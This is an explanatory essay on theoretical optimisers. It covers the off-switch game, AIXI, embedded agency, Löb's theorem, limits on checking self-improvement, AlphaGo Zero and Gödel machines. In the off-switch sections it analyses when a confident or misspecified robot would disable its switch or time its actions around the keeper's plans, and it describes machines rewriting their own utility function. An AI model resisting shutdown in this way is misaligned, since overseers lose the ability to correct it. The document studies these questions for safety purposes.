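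Waiting helps the robot because the person's decision depends on $U$. If lightning had a 50% chance of hitting the switch instead, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to act first.

A perfectly informed optimiser is like a robot that already knows the action is worth +10. The robot gets 10 whether it acts or defers to a rational person, so it gains nothing by deferring.

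The obvious objection is that people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| What the robot believes | Act | Switch itself off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent sure that the action is good | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Certain that it is good | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Certain that it is bad | −10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

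The unsure robot should still defer. The certain one does better to disable the switch and act if the action is good, or to switch itself off if it is bad. In general, if the robot gives the action a probability $p$ of being good and the person errs with probability $\varepsilon$, deferring is worth $10(p - \varepsilon)$ and acting is worth $20p - 10$. Deferring is then strictly best when

$$\varepsilon < p < 1 - \varepsilon$$

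So the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's best guess. If the person errs one time in ten, the robot should defer when $p$ is between 10 and 90 per cent. A perfectly informed optimiser is never wrong, so it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because its task is clear and a toddler is a poor judge of whether it is driving well. They also analyse people who make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

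$$\Delta = \sigma^{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. Its slope, $\pi'(U)$, measures how well the person tells good actions from bad ones. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's judgement, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, $\sigma^2$ goes to zero and only the loss remains.

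Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't do much for them. An unsure robot also may not stay unsure. In the game, its only source of information is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources may disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. In the 60 per cent case, a robot that could find out for certain would expect 6 from doing this and 5 from deferring to the fallible person.

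One reason a robot that knows exactly what people want might still need an off switch is that it may lack some fact about the world that a person has. The perfectly informed optimiser lacks no facts, so this reason doesn't apply to it. If its goal really is what the person wants, it will override the switch only when pressing it would be a mistake by the person's own standards.

If the designers got the goal wrong, the switch has no such significance. The optimiser compares $V_{\text{on}}$ with $V_{\text{off}}$ as it did at the vault, and it knows when anyone is going to press the switch. Suppose the vault needs one last repair on Friday. The machine has a reason to disable the switch if the keeper is going to press it on Monday, but it can leave the switch alone if the keeper is going to wait until Saturday.

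## Can an optimiser know everything about a world that contains it?

An optimiser that knows everything about a world knows what every machine in it will do. This is no problem for an optimiser outside the world, like a person playing a video game. But an optimiser inside the world must also know its own next choice, and other machines may react to its predictions. Whether it can know such things depends partly on what "unlimited computation" means.

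### Three strengths of unlimited computation

On the weakest reading of "unlimited computation", the optimiser can run any program for as long as it takes, without using up any resources, but it gets an answer only if the program finishes. That is enough to answer every computable question, meaning one that some program always answers correctly in finite time. Whether White can force a win in chess is one such question.

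The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, is not computable. A machine can still approach the answer by starting with "no", running the program, and switching to "yes" if it stops. The machine changes its answer at most once and ends up right, but even after a million years of "no", you can't tell whether that answer is final. Questions that an endless computation settles in this way are called limit-computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

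On the strongest reading, the optimiser has an oracle, an imaginary device that solves problems no program can solve. A halting oracle can immediately determine whether a given ordinary program will stop, but it can't do this for every program that consults a halting oracle. That requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limit for programs that consult it, and so on without end.

### Planning from outside the world

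If the world is finite and does not contain the optimiser, the weakest reading is enough. The backward calculation covers finitely many histories, and if all the probabilities and utilities are fractions, the optimiser can compare any two totals exactly.

Optimising is harder in a world that runs forever. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter consider an agent that knows the exact probabilities of its world, can compute them, and discounts the future so that its total reward is finite. They prove that a program can find, in finite time, a policy whose value is within any chosen margin of the best. It may find an exactly optimal policy only in the limit, because two actions may have the same value and it is hard to tell a tie from a tiny difference.

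Suppose an optimiser must choose between boxes A and B, each worth 1, while a program is running. If the program stops after $n$ steps and prints "A", box A gains a bonus of $2^{-n}$, and if it prints "B", box B gains the bonus. The optimiser can get within a thousandth of the best value by running the program for ten steps, since any later bonus is smaller than that, but to choose exactly right it must know whether the program will ever stop.

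No program that always finishes can get every such case right. If there were one, someone could write a program that ran it on this very game and then printed the name of the other box, so the chooser would have picked the wrong one. (A program can contain a complete description of itself, by a standard technique called quining.) An endless computation reaches the right answer by choosing A unless the program stops and prints "B".

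These errors are harmless, because the successors of a nearly optimal optimiser have almost nothing left to gain. So an optimiser that stands outside a known, computable world can use finite computation to get as close to its ceiling as you like. Seeing the whole state of the world also helps. Leike and Hutter note that in a standard class of problems where part of the state is hidden, planning is undecidable, meaning that no program solves every case.

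AIXI needs more computation because it weighs every computable world.

| Agent on an endless run | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within a chosen margin |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its world | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, original definition | May need an oracle | May need an oracle |
| AIXI, revised definition | Best known method needs an oracle | Limit-computable |

The original definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further rewards. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter revise the definition so that every reward counts, which also makes the agent easier to approximate. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because an ordinary machine can't approach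 anything harder.

They also prove that no version of AIXI is computable. Suppose one were. Then someone could program a world that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent does anything else. AIXI would consider this world among its candidates and would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. It would also give this world some fixed weight, so doing something else would look better, which contradicts the assumption that it was following its best policy. AIXI avoids this contradiction only because it is harder to compute than any world it considers, which also means that it never considers a world that contains it.

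### Putting the optimiser inside

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. One is that a complete record of the world would include a complete record of the agent's memory, which the record would already fill. A short description might avoid this, since a few laws and a starting state can determine everything that follows. But if the agent works out the consequences by simulating the world step by step, the simulation contains an agent running the same simulation, so it never finishes.

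Self-reference is a problem even if the optimiser has enough room to store a full model of its world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right, however much the mapmaker knows about them.

An optimiser could avoid this problem by not revealing its predictions, but leaving its own choice out of its calculations is harder.

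### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and knows that it will get whichever note it takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

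You would expect the search to fail. But given enough time it succeeds, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$ itself. Writing $\Box$ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".

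1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. Then the agent finds a proof and takes the 5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because an agent that takes the 5 gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can prove this too, because it has the agent's program and the rule for payment.
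5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

The agent ends up with $5 less than it could have had, even though every statement it proved is true. It took the $5 because it had proved that if it took the $10, it would get nothing, which is true only because it didn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More computation makes the mistake more likely, since an agent that stops searching for proofs early takes the $10 by default.

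Searching for short proofs first can help. An agent that does this, and accepts any proof about what the two notes are worth, will quickly find that the 5 is worth 5 and the 10 is worth 10. But if the payment rule is written in a more complicated but equivalent way, the spurious proof may be shorter.

Uncertainty doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then conclude that turning right would be disastrous, because it does so only when its circuits are damaged. Designers can make the agent sometimes choose at random so that it learns what each action leads to, but an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken out of habit. For example, a security guard might keep the job after one random theft, but an employer who could foresee regular theft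 would never hire the guard.

The perfectly informed optimiser, as defined so far, avoids the problem because the rules of its world, $\mu$, specify a response to every action, including those it will never take. For the two notes, the rules are that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. The optimiser compares these figures without predicting which action its own program will select.

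This works because someone has already divided the world into the optimiser and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant say that making this division is most of the work. It is easy for a robot with a single cable to its motors. If two robots run the same program in the same situation, it is much less clear whether one should treat the other's action as fixed or as part of its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as an open problem about what choosing is, and don't predict that intelligent machines will take the $5.

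### Can you predict a choice while making it?

Some philosophers say an optimiser can't know everything about a world that contains it, because while it deliberates it must treat several actions as open, so it can't be certain which one it will choose. They summarise this as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, applies this argument to AIXI, which plans its own actions and never predicts them.

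Similarly, if a program tries to predict its choice by running a copy of itself, the copy runs another copy, and no copy ever chooses. Standard probability theory also creates a problem, because it assumes that an agent is certain of every logical truth. An agent that knows its own program should therefore already know its action. Any other action then has probability zero, and the expected utility given that action is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

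On the other side, Demski and Garrabrant point out that people often know they will take the $10 and can easily say what they would get if they took the $5. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the slogan, but it is consistent with a weaker form, that the prediction can't be one of the reasons for the choice. People know they will take the $10 because they can see that it is worth more.

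The optimiser needs only the weaker form. It can know everything except its present choice, compare the actions, and then know its choice as well. It loses nothing by this, because the value of each action depends on what would follow from it and not on how likely the optimiser is to take it. (This is an inference, and it assumes that no other machine is reacting to a prediction of the choice.)

### Soares's objections to AIXI

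Nate Soares, a co-author of the Bit Universe resource-gathering model, objected to AIXI as an ideal for machines that exist inside their world. In his "Heating Up" game, which Wyeth describes, an agent stands before a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or try to break in and take all ten. Breaking in requires an enormous calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI can't account for the danger because it doesn't understand that its thinking runs on hardware.

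Wyeth doesn't think this is a good example. If an approximation to AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it can learn that some of them are followed by heat, and if it doesn't control them, the game is unfair. He prefers Samuel Alexander's example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it never considers that something other than its plan might determine its actions.

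In another of Soares's games, a second robot offers goods worth $100 in exchange for goods worth $1. It first inspects the first robot's memory and trades only if it finds a short fixed program that will complete the deal. A robot running AIXI can't write that program into its memory, because it controls only its outputs. Some readers blamed the wiring and replied that designers could connect the outputs to the memory. Soares answered that the robot might then stop being AIXI after one step, in which case the theorems about AIXI would no longer apply to it.

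The perfectly informed optimiser would handle all three cases if its rules of the world covered heat, radiation and the contents of its memory. It would know which rooms were dangerous and avoid them. In the Heating Up game it could take all ten prizes, because by definition its thinking uses no resources and so gives off no heat. Soares's objections are therefore strongest against using AIXI as a guide to real hardware.

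One way to make AIXI consider itself is to have it predict its actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI and show that it can fail to learn a world that simply repeats each action back to it. The failure requires an especially unlucky sequence of actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also show that rescaling its predicted probabilities to add up to 1 makes it learn any deterministic world. The worry remains that joint AIXI's actions come from a process that none of its hypotheses can describe.

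Wyeth has proposed a version that can describe itself. It can learn that radiation corrupts its actions, but it can also distrust itself too much. Suppose it is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island. It is unsure whether it would choose to swim once it was in the water, so it stays on the shore and never finds out. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent would be nearly optimal if it had enough confidence in itself, but has marked the proof as broken.

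### What reflective oracles repair

Two informed optimisers can't both predict everything, as the game of matching pennies shows. One player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), both players have unlimited computing power and know the exact state of the world, including each other's programs. If the first player is going to show heads, the second knows this and shows tails. But the first knows that too, so it shows tails instead. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly.

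A halting oracle doesn't help if both players have one, because it can't predict a machine that uses the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues define a different device, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that consult it. You give it a machine $M$ that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability $p$, and it answers 1 or 0 according to these rules:

$$\Pr(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad \Pr(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

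If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

A machine designed to contradict the oracle asks whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answered 1 less than half the time, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, and the rules would require the oracle always to answer 1. The same reasoning rules out answering 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must answer 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all machines at once.

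An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, and count each dollar as a hundredth of a unit of utility. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2} = \frac{0.15 - 0.20 + 1}{2} = 0.475$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half and takes the action that matches the answer. Since 0.475 is below one half, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent gets $20. If the actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly one half and a random answer would do no harm.

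In matching pennies, this method makes each player show heads exactly half the time. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of the world.

The result changes what "perfectly informed" can mean. An optimiser can't know the outcome of every plan if its world contains an equally well-informed rival playing matching pennies against it. But a weaker reading, on which the optimiser knows the rules and the exact probabilities, is consistent even in a world that contains other optimisers like it.

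A reflective oracle isn't a computer program, but Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary machine can approximate them. They use one to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. Agents can therefore hold consistent beliefs about one another and about themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related construction to define a learning agent that can consider worlds containing itself.

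Reflective oracles don't provide a way to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so in the $20 example Fallenstein and colleagues supply a separate description of the world with the agent's action replaced by 0 or 1. This is the same division between agent and world that prevents the optimiser from going wrong in the five-and-ten problem.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent trying to build a better reasoner. Suppose its successor will act only after proving that an action is safe. The agent can't check all these proofs beforehand, because the successor may find some that the agent hasn't thought of. The agent would instead try to prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true.

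To trust a successor that uses the same proof system, the agent has to prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" for every statement $P$. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every $P$, including the statement that a disastrous action is safe. A consistent agent therefore can't prove this rule for every $P$, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could accept a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

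The optimiser could also trust its successors without proof, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that such agents may put things off forever. Suppose an agent must press a button, but any day will do. Every morning it trusts tomorrow's version to press it, so no version ever does.

The perfectly informed optimiser can avoid both problems in a finite world. It can work out what its successor would do after every history and score the results, as the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model does, so it doesn't need a general rule about the successor's proofs. This method fails if the successor's computations may never end, or if the successor can react to the optimiser's verdict on it.

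### Why no checker accepts exactly the improvements

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved a general limit on such verdicts. They treat an agent as a program and measure its quality with a simple score, which is 1 if the program eventually stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A new program is an improvement if it scores higher than the old one.

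A checker is a program that takes the old program and a proposed replacement, and accepts or rejects the replacement. It must always halt. The theorem is that no checker is both sound, meaning that it accepts only improvements, and complete, meaning that it accepts all of them.

To prove it, suppose that such a checker exists. Let $p$ be a program that prints 0 and stops, so its score is 0. Now write a program $q$ that runs the checker on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$, and then does the following:

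- If the checker accepts $q$, it prints 0.
- If the checker rejects $q$, it prints 1.

Although $q$ has to refer to its own code, the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The program always stops because the checker does. If the checker accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement on $p$, so the checker isn't sound. If the checker rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so the checker isn't complete. Either way there is a contradiction. Moser and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

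The same argument works if we replace the simple score with any measure that depends only on what a program does, provided that one possible program does better than another. It also works if the checker uses random numbers and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the checker's code secret makes $q$ harder to write, but $q$ still exists. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, using programs that simulate and modify their own code.

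Moser and colleagues show that even a weaker requirement is impossible to meet. No searcher can find an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. The generator proposes one program that prints 0 if the searcher selects it and 1 otherwise, and fills the rest of the list with copies of $p$. The searcher then either selects the special program, which makes it a failure, or selects something else or nothing and misses an improvement.

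These are worst cases, and they don't rule out useful checkers or self-improvement. A checker can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. A more practical checker accepts a change only with a proof that it helps, as Gödel machines do. It is sound if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

The theorem therefore allows for improvement in machines with finite computation in an unbounded world. There may always be a better program that they can't recognise as better. But such a program can speed up a self-improvement loop only if a machine adopts it without knowing that it's an improvement.

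### Tests with a time limit

The difficulty disappears if quality means performance within a fixed limit. Moser and colleagues let each program run for at most $T$ steps and count it as a failure if it hasn't printed 1 by then. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A searcher can then try every proposal and, if any beat the old program, return one that does.

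The contrary program $q$ no longer works here. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and there are ten proposals. The searcher may need more than 10,000 steps to test them all, so a program that must run the searcher before printing anything will miss the deadline and score 0.

The same guarantee holds for an agent that interacts with a world, if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, the number of steps is fixed, computation per step is limited, and all rewards and probabilities are fractions. A world that meets these conditions is very close to the finite world in which the optimiser first calculated its best plan. In such a world the optimiser can identify every improvement to a program, but it finds none to make to its own plan because that plan is already the best one.

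A time limit brings a different risk. The test score can rise in every round while true quality falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs, which looks like this for ten tasks:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
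| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In each round, the program gets faster at one task and loses the ability to do another. The test can't detect the loss because it already counted the program's slow answer to that task as a failure. Nobody is trying to cheat, and no program refers to itself. The test scores alone would show five improvements in a row, although the last version solves half as many tasks as the first.

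A longer test would reveal the problem, so Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. An optimiser with unlimited computation has no reason to set a short limit.

### What an oracle would change

A halting oracle lifts several of these limits, as long as the other machines in the world are ordinary programs. The optimiser can tell an exact tie from a tiny difference in the game with two boxes. It can find out whether any proposed program will ever stop and, if so, run it to see what it prints, so it accepts every improvement and rejects everything else. It can also count the slow answers that a timed test misses. The contrary program $q$ can't defeat it, because $q$ can't reproduce the optimiser's verdict without the oracle.

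If the proposed programs can use the same oracle, the impossibility theorem applies again, because one of them can run the new checker and do the opposite. A reflective oracle changes this into a question about chance. If $q$ asks it for a verdict and then contradicts the answer, $q$ must succeed exactly half the time. The optimiser knows those odds, but it can't know beforehand whether $q$ will succeed on a particular run. (These consequences follow from the proofs, although Moser and colleagues don't discuss oracles of this kind.)

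An oracle doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that could ask whether a proof exists would learn of the spurious proof immediately and take the $5. Nor does an oracle remove the Löbian obstacle, because that obstacle limits what a consistent proof system can prove. A halting oracle lets the optimiser directly examine the behaviour of an ordinary successor, but not that of a successor with an oracle as strong as its own.

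## What changes when computation is limited?

Suppose a machine knows the rules and current state of its world but can do only a limited number of calculations per hour. Its only uncertainty is logical, because it hasn't worked out which plan is best. It can improve at its task without learning any new facts about its world, as a Go-playing program has done.

### Gaining strength from the rules alone

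*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017. It started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random settings, and its training used no human games.

For each position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move in its practice games, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. The simulations favour moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The number of simulations a move receives is usually a much better guide to its quality than the probability the network first gave it.

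Training then adjusts the network to match the results of the search and to predict who won. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search uses 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training pushes the network's figure towards 62.5 per cent. The network can then estimate directly what previously took a search to find, so the next search starts from better guesses and looks further ahead. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round makes the program slightly stronger and improves the games it learns from.

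After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It had rediscovered standard professional corner sequences, and later it played some previously unknown ones more often. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

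A program using a larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without searching. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four. If the scale holds over such a wide gap, the odds in favour of the version that searches are more than 100,000 to 1. Both versions have the same network and the same rules, and differ only in how much computation they use during the game.

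None of this took any new information about Go, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. The perfectly informed optimiser would have played perfectly in its first game, and 4.9 million practice games would have added nothing. Logical uncertainty alone is therefore enough to make self-improvement possible. (AlphaGo Zero is only a partial example of the recursive kind. Each version produced better training games for the next, but people had designed the network and the training method, and the program could change neither.)

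### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a Twitter version of the argument that no program can improve itself without outside help. This version defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions from the available information. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe it is to list the tosses.

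Write $K(p)$ for the complexity of a program $p$. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that $p$ writes a successor $q$ without any input from outside.
2. "Run $p$ and take what it writes" is then a complete description of $q$, so $K(q) \le K(p) + c$, where $c$ is a small constant that covers the instruction itself.
3. A more intelligent program must be more complex than a less intelligent one.
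4. So $q$ can't be more intelligent than $p$, apart from whatever the small constant allows.

The second step is correct. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky agrees that no closed system can raise its own Kolmogorov complexity unless it has a source of true randomness. But he warns that this has little to do with complexity in the everyday sense. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a program that simulates the entire history of the universe has a complexity of about 500 bits. A program that prints only the Earth needs far more bits, because it also has to specify which planet to print.

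The mistake is in the third step. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that adding random bits to a program would raise its complexity without improving its mathematics. A simpler program can also be better. Suppose a program multiplies by looking up the answer in a table that contains a thousand random misprints. Any description of the program has to list the misprints. A program that uses long multiplication is much shorter and always right, so a program that replaced its table with long multiplication would improve itself while becoming simpler.

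You could object that the argument concerns a program that is already the simplest at its level of ability. The programs people write are very unlikely to be that simple, and even the simplest program could write a faster successor.

### A successor that already has the answers

In reply to the Twitter argument, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A program set to learn Go by playing one game against itself differs from one set to play $10^{20}$ games only in the few characters that specify the number. Their complexity is almost the same, but someone who needs a strong Go player soon needs the program that has already finished its $10^{20}$ practice games.

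Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop this into a theory of what a limited observer can learn. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program $P$ that gives the shortest total description of the data:

$$\min_{P}\; \Big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program, which must run within the time limit, and the other term is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's "epiplexity". It measures the structure that the observer can find, while the other term measures what still looks random to it.

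They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The rules are equally short, but the results were very different:

| Rule | What the model could learn | What still looked random |
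|---|---|---|
| 15 | Very little, because the pattern is simple | Very little |
| 30 | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| 54 | A great deal, and more with more computation | A moderate amount |

An observer with unlimited computation would apply the rule 48 times and get every row exactly right, so it would have nothing to learn in any of these cases. Under rule 54, a limited observer can discover regularities that nobody wrote into the rule and that save it from working out every step. Go is similar because its rules fit on a page but a strong player's knowledge takes up megabytes.

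Rule 30 illustrates that more computation doesn't always produce anything useful, at least within the amount available to a machine. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the same measure to language models that train on tasks they generate. If the tasks are too simple or too hard for the current model, it stops improving.

Byrnes also listed three kinds of unused potential that a program could exploit without first becoming more complex:

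- **Inferences it hasn't drawn.** A program given the axioms of mathematics doesn't immediately have every theorem.
- **Data it hasn't read.** He doubted that any AI had watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube.
- **Plans it hasn't carried out.** An early general AI probably wouldn't be doing every remote job at once while starting countless new projects.

Only the inferences a system has not yet drawn are purely a matter of logical uncertainty. Data it has not read can contain new facts, and carrying out more plans may just mean running more copies, which Byrnes thinks should count as self-improvement. The perfectly informed optimiser cannot improve in any of these ways.

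### What remains true in the argument

A program can't find out how a hidden coin landed by building a cleverer program. Byrnes accepts this part of the argument but says that people who expect recursive self-improvement don't deny it.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves a mathematical limit on programs that watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Even with unlimited time and data, a program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$.

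For any predictor $p$, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of $p$'s guess, so $p$ is always wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than $p$, because a program can generate it by running $p$ and flipping each guess. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity. A successor written by a 1,000-bit program has a complexity of at most about 1,000 bits, so it can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 bits.

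This limits how many worlds a program can be sure of mastering, but not how well it can do in one of them. Legg also shows that a trivial predictor can learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence is a billion random symbols followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every symbol after the first billion.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar limit on programs that try to solve the halting problem. A solver can't succeed for all programs much more complex than itself. He stresses that real solvers would fall far short of this upper bound. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem for every machine with up to 50.

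For a machine that knows its world, the limit is even less of an obstacle. A perfect Go player has a very low complexity, because a short program could find the best move by working backwards through every possible game. AlphaGo Zero was almost certainly more complex than that, since its network had millions of settings that began as random numbers. The Kolmogorov argument therefore sets no barrier between AlphaGo Zero and perfect play. The barrier is time, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure. (This is an inference from the definition.)

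### How a Gödel machine improves itself

AlphaGo Zero couldn't rewrite its own training method. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposes a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

The machine starts with a program $p$ that has two parts. One deals with the world and is usually far from optimal, and the other searches for proofs. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes how they work together.

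The machine begins with a list of axioms, which are formal statements about itself and its world. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware's memory, what resources computations and actions use, how the world may respond, what the memory contains at the start, and what utility function the machine should maximise. They include the full text of $p$. The machine also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, so it can reason about a world it knows only partly.

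The machine searches for proofs by testing short programs that write them. The search runs in phases, each twice as long as the last, and divides the time in each phase among the programs according to a probability that is higher for shorter programs. In phase 10, for example, a program with a probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step. The programs can add to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something they have read from the machine's memory, so they can't insert a false step.

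**The target theorem.** Besides a proof, each of these programs can write a proposed rewrite, called the switchprog. The search is looking for a proof that

$$u(\text{run the switchprog at time } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{keep running } p \text{ at time } t_1)$$

where $u$ is expected utility. The theorem names a particular time because finding and checking a proof takes time, and a rewrite that would have helped a minute ago may be useless now. The machine doesn't need to calculate either side exactly, only to prove which is larger. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a much-used subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install, even if nobody can say how much utility either version will earn.

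When the machine finds such a proof, it checks that $t_1$ hasn't passed, changes a bit called the switchbit from 0 to 1, waits until $t_1$ and hands control to the switchprog. The switchprog can rewrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware. It can replace the proof searcher, the axioms or even the utility function, if the machine has proved the change worthwhile under its current utility function.

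Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that switching to it is worth more than continuing to run $p$, including the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 12. If it could expect 15 by waiting for a better one, after allowing for the delay, the target theorem is false and the machine can't prove it from true axioms. If waiting is worth only 11, the theorem is true, and the machine switches if it finds a proof in time.

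So the rewrite beats whatever the machine would have achieved by searching for longer, but it need not be the best program that exists. A machine with a slow searcher and little time may correctly adopt only a small change. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00 p.m. when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to optimise its route, but it can prove that it should leave now and work out the details later.

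Other rewrites could be much larger. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. If the best policy were to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, it might delete its proof searcher, much as the robot in the maze could replace its planner with a three-line script.

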